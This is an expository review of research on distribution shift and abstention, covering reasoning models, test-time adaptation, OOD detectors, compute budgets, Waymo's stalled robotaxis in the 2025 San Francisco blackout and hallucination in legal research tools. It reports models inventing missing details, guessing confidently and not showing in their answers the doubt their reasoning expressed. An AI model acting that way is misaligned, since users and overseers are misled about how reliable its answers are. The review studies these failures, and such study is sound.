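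Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from, and abstention fell even on maths and science questions, which the reasoning training had covered. The models often invented the detail missing from a question and then solved it. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that did not appear in the final answer. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable maths questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell.

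Later work supports this finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, across six model families. It also found that changing the training reward improves abstention. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often don't show this in their answers. If so, part of the problem is turning that information into a decision to abstain.

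### Abstention in newer models

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all set to high reasoning effort. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers and included the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice.

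When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. The Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and the Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

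Frequent abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the right option is missing. Astra answered 37% of the questions when the right option was present and 26% when it was not. Astra had the best score on the benchmark's overall measure, which counts right answers and justified abstentions, but its 54.1% was only 4.1 points above the 50% that a system would get by always abstaining.

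Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is among the options. Abstaining may be reasonable when a model can't identify that answer, so some of Astra's 63% may be appropriate abstentions. Automated checks, not human experts, approved the questions. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' pretraining data, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the material was.

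A model that abstains too readily leaves some questions unanswered even when the evidence is sufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested models on answering questions from retrieved documents. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained in every task where the documents contradicted each other, which many other models failed to do. But it also abstained on 25.9% of the answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini.

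Abstention also depends on the answer options and instructions a model is given. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude agents scientific tasks and then withdrew the data they needed. Adding an "insufficient data" answer option raised the agents' sensitivity to the withdrawal from 0.25 to 0.44. Without such an option, an agent may pick an answer because the format requires one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention.

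### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring affects training, because developers choose data and methods that raise benchmark scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

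The same group's later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. The paper proposes stating the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L).

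They tested the proposal with a simple check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. With the scoring rule stated in the question, systems with the check scored higher for all four models at every penalty. (When errors had no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

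Stating the rule made the models abstain more, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong.

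This experiment shows that different grading would favour a more careful system. But it did not train a model under the new rule, so it can't show how much better such a model would abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues offer more direct evidence that training rewards affect abstention. They tested published versions of one open model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example answers and then from people's preferences, but it fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could confirm as correct. They suggest that such a clear-cut reward teaches a model to give definite answers.

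Reinforcement learning can also reward abstention directly if the training set includes questions the model should decline to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses this approach with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learns to decline such questions and explain what is missing.

### Shifts that confidence does not reveal

Some gaps in a model's knowledge show up in its answers. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model that lacks a fact tends to give different answers on different tries. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and gave three different wrong dates. Comparing two of them would have revealed the problem. An unfamiliar domain can also lower a model's confidence. BERT was less confident on the sets outside SQuAD, although its confidence was still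 too high.

A shift that changes only the correct answer leaves no such signal. If the question and the model's parameters stay the same, so does everything the system computes from them, including the probabilities, the spread of answers over repeated tries, a trained checker's rating and the replies to verification questions. No threshold on any of these can therefore separate cases before the change from cases after it. This applies to both concept shift and outdated facts. For example, a model that consistently said Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain when that was true will say so just as consistently now that it is false.

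Reversing a spurious correlation can have the same effect. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is as confident on the test set, where colour usually indicates the wrong label, as it is on the training set.

Unanswerable questions are hard to detect when they resemble answerable ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang tried to identify them in a later version of SQuAD, where some passages don't contain the answer. A threshold on the model's confidence scored 53.1% and their trained checker scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for treating every question the same way.

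A system could decline all questions about footballers' current teams because players change teams. That would prevent the error about Messi, but it would also withhold correct answers about players who have not moved.

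## Experiments that vary training and inference methods together

Most of the experiments so far test one method at a time, or compare a training-time method with an inference-time one. A developer who uses both needs to know whether the inference-time method still helps after the training-time one has been applied. Researchers can test this with a *crossed design*, in which they try each inference-time method on several differently trained models.

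The smallest crossed design has four measurements, taken with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 60% of shifted inputs, better training alone raises this to 70%, and test-time adaptation alone raises it to 68%. If the two gains add, using both gives 78%, but we can't tell from the first three measurements whether they will. A result of 72% would mean that the gains overlap, perhaps because both methods correct the same errors. A result of 66% would mean that adaptation harms the trained model, and 85% would mean that each method makes the other more effective.

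The comparison also depends on whether researchers report gains in points or as the share of errors removed. An increase of 8 points removes 20% of the ordinary model's errors but 27% of the trained model's, because the trained model starts with fewer errors.

Some training and inference methods are designed to work together, as when a model is fine-tuned on inferences it drew in context, or trained to use retrieved passages. More often, developers combine methods that different groups designed separately.

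### Adapting models that are already fine-tuned

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 test-time adaptation methods on CLIP and related models. Eight adapt to a single image, and seven adapt to a stream of images that arrive one at a time. Of the 15 datasets, ten cover specialised subjects, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, and five are ImageNet and its variants. Every method started from the same models and used the settings its designers recommended.

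TPT is a typical single-image method. It makes 63 distorted copies of the image, keeps the versions with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. ZERO takes a vote among the confident versions instead. TDA, a streaming method, stores features of earlier images and uses them to correct later predictions. ECALP, also a streaming method, builds a graph that links test images to one another and to the class names, then spreads labels along the links. If an unclear photo resembles several earlier ones that CLIP labelled as irises, the graph can move its label towards iris.

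Sheng and colleagues tested each of these methods with three kinds of fine-tuning. CoOp learns a text prompt from 16 labelled ImageNet photos per class. MaPLe learns extra inputs for both the text and image parts of the model. TeCoA retrains the image part on slightly perturbed ImageNet photos to make the model harder to mislead. The table shows average accuracy on the ten specialised datasets, which none of the fine-tuning used.

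| Adaptation method | CLIP | CoOp | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 56.2% | 36.2% |
| TPT (single image) | 57.8% | 57.1% | 36.0% |
| ZERO (single image) | 55.8% | 56.0% | 34.5% |
| TDA (stream) | 58.1% | 58.4% | 40.0% |
| BoostAdapter (stream) | 58.6% | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| ECALP (stream) | 59.4% | 58.5% | 41.2% |
| DPE (stream) | 57.6% | 51.0% | 18.2% |

The paper concludes that adaptation works poorly with fine-tuned models, and the results for single-image methods support this. On TeCoA, five of the six methods tested lowered accuracy, and the sixth raised it by only 0.3 points. On CoOp, all but one of the single-image methods lowered accuracy or raised it by less than a point.

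The streaming methods don't fit the conclusion as well. ECALP gained 3.5 points on CLIP, 2.3 on CoOp and 5.0 on TeCoA. TeCoA had more errors to correct, however. ECALP removed about 8% of the errors of both CLIP and TeCoA, and 5% of CoOp's. TDA and BoostAdapter gained almost as much on CoOp as on CLIP, so their gains added to CoOp's, although CoOp's own gain was only 0.4 points.

With ECALP applied to both, plain CLIP scored 0.9 points higher than CoOp. A developer who planned to use ECALP or TPT on similar data would have done slightly better without CoOp. Sheng and colleagues suggest that CoOp has already corrected the model's decision boundaries, leaving little for adaptation to improve. But CoOp raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, while TPT's gain was a point smaller on CoOp than on plain CLIP, so shared corrections can't account for the whole loss. Another possible reason is that CoOp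 and TPT both change the text prompt, while TDA does not. That would not explain ECALP's smaller gain on CoOp, since ECALP doesn't change the prompt either.

Combining two methods can sharply reduce accuracy. DPE raised accuracy by 1.8 points on CLIP but lowered it by 5.2 points on CoOp and 18.1 on TeCoA, where accuracy on pet breeds fell from 76.0% to 2.8%. Settings chosen for ordinary CLIP may not suit a retrained model.

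Sheng and colleagues tested MaPLe on a larger network, where ECALP raised CLIP from 63.7% to 68.0% and MaPLe from 64.6% to 67.8%. ECALP eliminated MaPLe's initial lead over CLIP, as it had with CoOp's.

The best method also depends on the shift. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that standard models misclassify, ECALP lowered the larger CLIP network's accuracy from 47.8% to 47.4%, while ZERO raised it to 59.8%. SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, was tested only with single-image methods. One of these, ZERO, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.1% to 61.8% but lowered its average on the specialised datasets from 73.9% to 71.4%. The comparisons with CoOp, MaPLe and TeCoA cover only the specialised datasets, so they don't show whether ZERO's gains on ImageNet-A would remain after fine-tuning.

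TeCoA's accuracy in the table is low because its training trades accuracy for resistance to perturbed images. The benchmark measured that resistance after adaptation only for ordinary CLIP, so it doesn't show whether TeCoA remains resistant when adapted with ECALP.

### The effect of adaptation on confidence

Sheng and colleagues also measured how adaptation changes CLIP's calibration. They sorted predictions into 20 confidence ranges and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each range by the number of predictions in it. On the specialised datasets, this *expected calibration error* was 5.7% for unadapted CLIP, 9.2% with TDA, 11.3% with TPT and 32.2% with ECALP.

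On the flower photos, ECALP was right 66.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 33.8%. A system with the same accuracy that was 100% confident in every answer would have the same calibration error. If ECALP's confidence is that high, a rule to abstain below 80% confidence would withhold almost no answers, even though about a third of them are wrong.

A developer could instead decline the tenth of inputs on which the model is least confident, regardless of the confidence values, but calibration error doesn't measure whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

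Adaptation also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising images that belonged to none of the available classes. When Sheng and colleagues removed half of the class names, unadapted CLIP separated the images of removed classes from the rest with an AUC of 66.2%, where 50% is chance. The single-image adaptation methods lowered the AUC to between 62.1% and 65.6%.

ECALP processed 1,000 images in 78 seconds, compared with 71 for unadapted CLIP, and used no more memory. TPT took 442 seconds and used about ten times as much memory. ECALP would be a good choice on the specialised datasets for a system that never abstains. If the system passes doubtful cases to a person, TDA may be better, since it achieves nearly two thirds of ECALP's accuracy gain with much less damage to calibration.

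### Chain of thought on perturbed images

Some kinds of training may make inference-time methods more effective. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra inference computation makes a model more robust when its training data already cover the parts of the shifted input. They call this the *robustness from inference compute hypothesis*.

One of their examples shows why this might be true. LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images, described a perturbed photo of a water bird as a picture of a person swimming. When they gave only this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it failed to name the bird with either a small or a large reasoning budget, because the description left out the information needed to identify it.

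To test the hypothesis, the experiment compared LLaVA-v1.5 with two related models. FARE's image component was briefly fine-tuned on perturbed images, while Delta2 was trained on them throughout. Each model classified 200 images, with 30 possible answers per image. Each image had an original version and a version that other researchers had perturbed to mislead models.

| Model | Original images | With chain of thought | Perturbed images | With chain of thought |
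|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Chain of thought raised accuracy on perturbed images by 6.5 points for LLaVA (p = 0.042) and 11 points for Delta2 (p = 0.0045). Only Delta2's gain was statistically significant at the 0.01 threshold that McDonald and colleagues set.

One model's gain was significant and the other's was not, but this does not show that the gains differ. Out of 200 images, chain of thought produced a net gain of 13 for LLaVA and 22 for Delta2. The reported p-values imply that the standard error of this nine-image difference is about ten images, if changes in the two models' answers are independent, so chance could easily produce the difference. The paper does not report a direct test, which would compare how each model's answer changed on the same image.

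The pattern across all the models is more suggestive. LLaVA gained 12.5 points on the original images, about twice as much as on the perturbed ones, whereas FARE and Delta2 gained about the same on both. Two much larger models not trained on perturbed images also gained more on the original images. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 10.5 points on the original images and 5 on the perturbed ones, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 5 on the original images and 0.5 on the perturbed ones.

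Another experiment gives better evidence for the hypothesis. McDonald and colleagues spent extra computation by repeating a helpful instruction in the prompt, and counted how many steps an automated search needed to find a perturbation that misled the model. With five repetitions, the average rose from 6.2 to 7.4 steps for LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. The Delta2 averages had standard errors of about 8 steps, so that increase is harder to attribute to noise. However, the test used only four images with three questions each, and repeating an instruction is not the same as reasoning.

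McDonald and colleagues' results with InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason, complicate the hypothesis. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens helped substantially only after the researchers had retrained the model's image component on perturbed images. Some retrained versions had lost more accuracy on ordinary images in exchange for resistance to perturbations, and these gained little from longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. If so, training and inference methods can reinforce each other up to a point, after which their benefits overlap, and the hypothesis doesn't specify where that point is.

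Wu, Xiang and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that longer reasoning can also reduce robustness when outsiders can see the intermediate steps.

In the test with 200 images, training mattered more than chain of thought on the perturbed images. Delta2 scored 62.0% on them without chain of thought, while LLaVA scored 44.5% with it. On the original images, though, LLaVA led Delta2 by 9.5 points when both used chain of thought. If a share m of the images is perturbed, LLaVA's accuracy with chain of thought is 82.0 − 37.5m and Delta2's is 72.5 + 0.5m, so Delta2 is more accurate overall only when m exceeds 25%. Even below that share, a service where people have a reason to submit misleading images might choose Delta2, because its errors would be harder to cause deliberately.

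### Training recipes and detectors

A system that abstains or searches only on unfamiliar inputs needs a way to detect them, and many developers add a detector to a model after training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested how the training recipe affects such detectors. They took 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet, with recipes that varied the distortions applied to training images, the learning schedule and the training objective. They ran 21 detectors on every version, using eight sets of images from outside ImageNet's classes.

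The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in detection performance, measured by AUC. The particular combination of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector did alone. A detector's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a given model.

Average detection performance improved with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, though the correlation was weak (−0.08).

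Some of the best detectors are specialised for models trained in the standard way. ReAct, for example, caps unusually strong activations, because unfamiliar images tend to produce them in those models. Training methods that blend pairs of images or discourage very confident predictions change the activations and can make the cap less useful. GRAM compares an image's statistics at many layers of the network with those of the training images. Its AUC on the 56 models was on average only 1.7 points below its AUC on the standard model.

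Detectors also differ in what they detect. The table gives average AUCs for three of them.

| Detector | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar images from familiar ones answered correctly | Unfamiliar images from familiar ones answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
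| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The highest class probability can be used to find many of the familiar images that a model misclassifies, but it often doesn't separate them from unfamiliar images. GRAM separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones whether or not the model classifies the familiar ones correctly, but it doesn't help find the misclassified ones. A system that should abstain on both unfamiliar images and familiar images it would misclassify may need two scores.

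For models trained with advanced recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend that developers either use detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or test detectors on their own model. The study used one type of network so that design differences would not affect the comparison, though a preliminary check on vision transformers gave similar results. Like most work on OOD detection, the study covers only new classes of object. It includes no language models.

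### Dividing a compute budget

Training and inference also draw on the same budget. Zhao points out that training a larger model has a large up-front cost but improves the answers to all later questions, while extra inference computation improves one answer and can go to the questions that need it. If a tenth of questions are unfamiliar and the system spends ten times as much computation on those, the average computation per question rises by 90%, compared with 900% if the system did so for every question. This saving requires a detector that can recognise the unfamiliar questions.

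Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed separate compute budgets for training and inference and looked for the best model within them. By the usual estimates, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and generating one token in each of k attempts takes 2Nk. A smaller model can therefore train on more text and make more attempts within the same budgets.

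They extend a standard formula for a model's loss with a term for the number of attempts:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here E is the loss that remains however large N, D and k become, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to measured results. This formula and a second one, which predicts accuracy directly, were fitted to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both favoured much smaller models trained on far more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would give.

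Results from actual models matched the prediction on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, while the best conventionally trained model, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. Within their budgets, the small model could train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts per question, while the larger one could train on about 9 billion tokens and make two attempts. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training sets.

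These scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so a system can match them only if it can pick out the right attempt. If every LAMBADA question were equally hard, the scores would imply a single-attempt accuracy of about 2.5% for the small model and about 13% for the larger one. A system with no reliable way to check answers would then do much better with the larger model. Some winning scores were also tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. None of the tests varied how unfamiliar the questions were.

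Three papers use simplified mathematical models to study the trade-off between training and inference. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts help more than extra training when the scorer that selects among them is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds that training also makes each further attempt more productive, up to a point. Before that point, the best split of a fixed budget puts more into training than a calculation ignoring this effect would suggest. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that more computation at inference can reduce the number of examples needed in each training prompt, and that training tasks should be diverse, relevant and sufficiently hard.

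### Training for the way a model will be used

Training that improves a model's accuracy with one attempt can reduce its accuracy with many. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a harder one in 5%. Its average accuracy is 27.5% with one attempt per problem, and its average chance of at least one correct answer in 50 attempts is 96%. If more training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 95% but lowers it on the harder one to 0.1%, average accuracy with one attempt rises to 47.6%, while the average with 50 attempts falls to 52%. The model now puts so much probability on its usual approach to the harder problem that it rarely tries another.

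*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) reports that continued ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of mathematical reasoning problems that a model solved in at least one of N attempts. The paper attributes this decline to overconfidence, and a training loss that limits the model's confidence reversed it.

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) generalises the remedy by deriving a training objective from the inference method a developer plans to use. If p is the chance that one attempt is right, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its slope with respect to p is N(1 − p)^(N−1). With 100 attempts, the slope is about 37 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 0.5, so an objective based on the chance of at least one success concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. Ordinary training would keep raising p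 from 0.5 towards 1, even though 100 attempts would almost certainly solve that problem.

Limiting the length of answers during training can have a similar side effect. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small reasoning models on maths problems. Answers that reached the limit without finishing earned no reward, which is common practice because training on long answers takes a lot of compute. They tested the models on 60 AIME competition problems, with inference limits both below and above the training limit.

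After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 points above the original model when both could write up to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points below it when both could write up to 64,000. This reversal occurred in all 18 runs, which covered three model families, two training limits per family and three random seeds. The next table shows single runs of Qwen3.5-4B with a training limit of about 8,000 tokens.

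| Training | 8,000 tokens at inference | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Strong penalty for departing from the original model | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Easier training problems | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Forced answer when the limit is reached | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

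A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would choose the standard training, while one who tested at 64,000 would keep the original model. The changes in the last three rows preserved more of the original model's ability to use long answers, but each lost some or all of the gain at 8,000 tokens.

Part of the gain from training at low token limits comes from the model learning to finish its answer within the limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original model reached the limit on every AIME problem. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced it to answer at that point, accuracy rose by only 8.9 points on AIME but by 56.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, the model had evidently often worked out the answer already but kept reasoning. On AIME, training also enabled the model to reach correct answers in fewer steps.

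The lost ability was hard to recover at inference. Making the model trained with the 4,000-token limit continue its reasoning did not change its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit. The damage depends on the answers used in training and can occur without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions left accuracy at 64,000 tokens at 83.0%, while fine-tuning on long solutions that had been cut short reduced it to 40.4%.

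Shorter reasoning reduced accuracy less on other tasks. At 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA and 1.0 below on a coding benchmark. Its answers averaged 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200 on GPQA, and 8,300 instead of 38,300 on coding. For many uses, the shorter answers would justify a small loss of accuracy.

The experiment does not isolate distribution shift, since AIME resembles the maths in the training set. But an unfamiliar problem may well need more steps than the training problems did, and a model trained this way can no longer make good use of a higher limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested models of only four to five billion active parameters, mostly on maths. They suggest training with several limits, or training a model to take account of a limit stated in the prompt. Models without such training largely ignored the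 stated limit.

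## Observations of deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose the distribution shift and counted the wrong answers. Records of deployed systems show which shifts occur in practice and what harm they cause, including to people who never used the system. But these records rarely include a comparison group, because the same event doesn't happen twice with a different system in place. The training data are usually secret, and the company whose system failed often controls the records of the failure. The public evidence on robotaxis and legal research tools is better than most, because officials questioned the robotaxi operator and academics audited the legal tools.

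### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company prepares its cars for rare situations during training. One part of its foundation model combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, uses Gemini's general knowledge to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a clear lane. Waymo then trains smaller models that can run in the cars to imitate these large ones. It also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, and turns examples of poor driving on real roads into corrected training data. At inference, a separate layer in the car checks each planned path.

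A car that is still uncertain can in effect abstain by stopping and sending a request to a remote agent. The agent responds with advice, which the car's software can accept or reject. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and sometimes to request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Dark lights were more common in the December outage, which makes it closer to a label shift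 than to an unfamiliar kind of input.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some traffic lights were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for human confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions without working lights while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The filing doesn't include the number of requests, the waiting times or the reason the surge came at 5 pm. Sunset was at around that time and may have made the junctions harder to judge.

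Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it. Later accounts of the city's hearing mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to confuse stops with cars. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as when cars were stuck in traffic. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so even if every stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

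A few stops did serious harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

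Waymo says its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that comparison would not include harm from a delayed ambulance. There is no comparison for the night itself. Traffic was already bad enough that police had to direct it at some junctions, and nobody knows how much better it would have been without the robotaxis.

### Why escalation fails under a shared shift

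Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the stoppages an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). In a simple queueing model, a fleet can come to a halt even when each car follows a sensible rule. The model's numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones.

Suppose 800 cars are on the road, 12 agents are on duty, and each request takes an agent one minute on average. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once every two hours of driving. That makes 6.7 requests a minute, and the agents can handle 12. If the requests are independent, the standard queueing formula (Erlang C) implies that about 5% of requests wait for a free agent, and those wait 11 seconds on average.

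If a power cut raises the rate to one request per half hour of driving, the cars initially send 27 requests a minute, more than twice what the agents can handle. After half an hour, about 280 cars are stopped. The number eventually levels off at 440, because stopped cars send no new requests and the 360 still driving send 12 a minute, as many as the agents can handle. The average stop then lasts 37 minutes, more than thirty times as long as before the power cut, although requests per hour of driving have only quadrupled.

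A large fleet is normally easier to staff, because one car tends to request help when others don't need it. A shift that affects many cars at once removes this advantage. The model also doesn't account for stopped cars blocking one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

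The abstention rule described earlier treats the penalty for abstaining as fixed. In a power cut, that penalty rises with the number of other cars already waiting, which the car's own confidence doesn't reflect. Applied literally, the rule would then have cars cross at lower confidence, which could cause crashes. The safer options are to take cars off the road before the queue forms, add agents, or give the cars information that justifies higher confidence. In the example, adding agents would mean having at least 27 on duty, although fewer than seven are busy on an ordinary day.

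### Fixes and later stoppages

Waymo's main fixes reduce the number of requests and detect a surge sooner. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

Bayes' rule shows why a blackout marker could help, though Waymo hasn't explained how its cars use the marker. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 1,000 is out, and that the software mistakes one working light in 1,000 for a dark one but never misses a light that is out. When a light looks dark, the chance that it is out is only about 50%, so it is reasonable for the car to request confirmation. If 90% of the lights in a marked region are out, the chance rises to 99.99%. This is the same kind of correction as the one for pneumonia in January.

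Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had improved staffing for major incidents. Its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, so outsiders can't judge whether the staff could handle another surge. From July 2026, a state law was due to require that emergency services be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

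On the training side, in February Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that can generate very rare events, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Simulating one car at a junction where the traffic lights were out would probably not have revealed December's problem, since the cars could usually cross such junctions. The simulation would have had to include hundreds of cars and the people answering their requests.

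Two later events affected many cars at once without a power cut. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck during a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). A blackout marker would not help on a flooded street. These events show that shared shifts recur, but it isn't clear whether remote agents were overloaded on either occasion, so the same queue may not have formed again.

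### Legal research tools with retrieval

Lawyers need answers that are correct for a particular jurisdiction and date, and courts keep changing the law after a model's training ends. The publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and both companies promoted RAG as a way to avoid invented answers.

To test this, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes over time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 rested on a false premise. People then read every answer and put it in one of three categories:

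- *Accurate*: the answer is correct and cites sources that support it.
- *Hallucinated*: the answer contains a false statement, or cites a source that doesn't support it.
- *Incomplete*: the tool declines, gives an irrelevant reply, or makes correct statements without citing a source.

The three legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated most often, and only 42% of its answers were accurate. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, at 65%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about half as often as the Westlaw tool, but more than 60% of its replies were incomplete. When incomplete replies are excluded, at least 42% of its answers were hallucinated, about the same share as for the Westlaw tool, so much of the difference in their overall rates came from Ask Practical Law AI answering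 fewer questions fully.

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three commercial products. The Westlaw tool appears to use GPT-4, so the difference is some evidence that retrieval helped. But the products may also differ from plain GPT-4 in their instructions and checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

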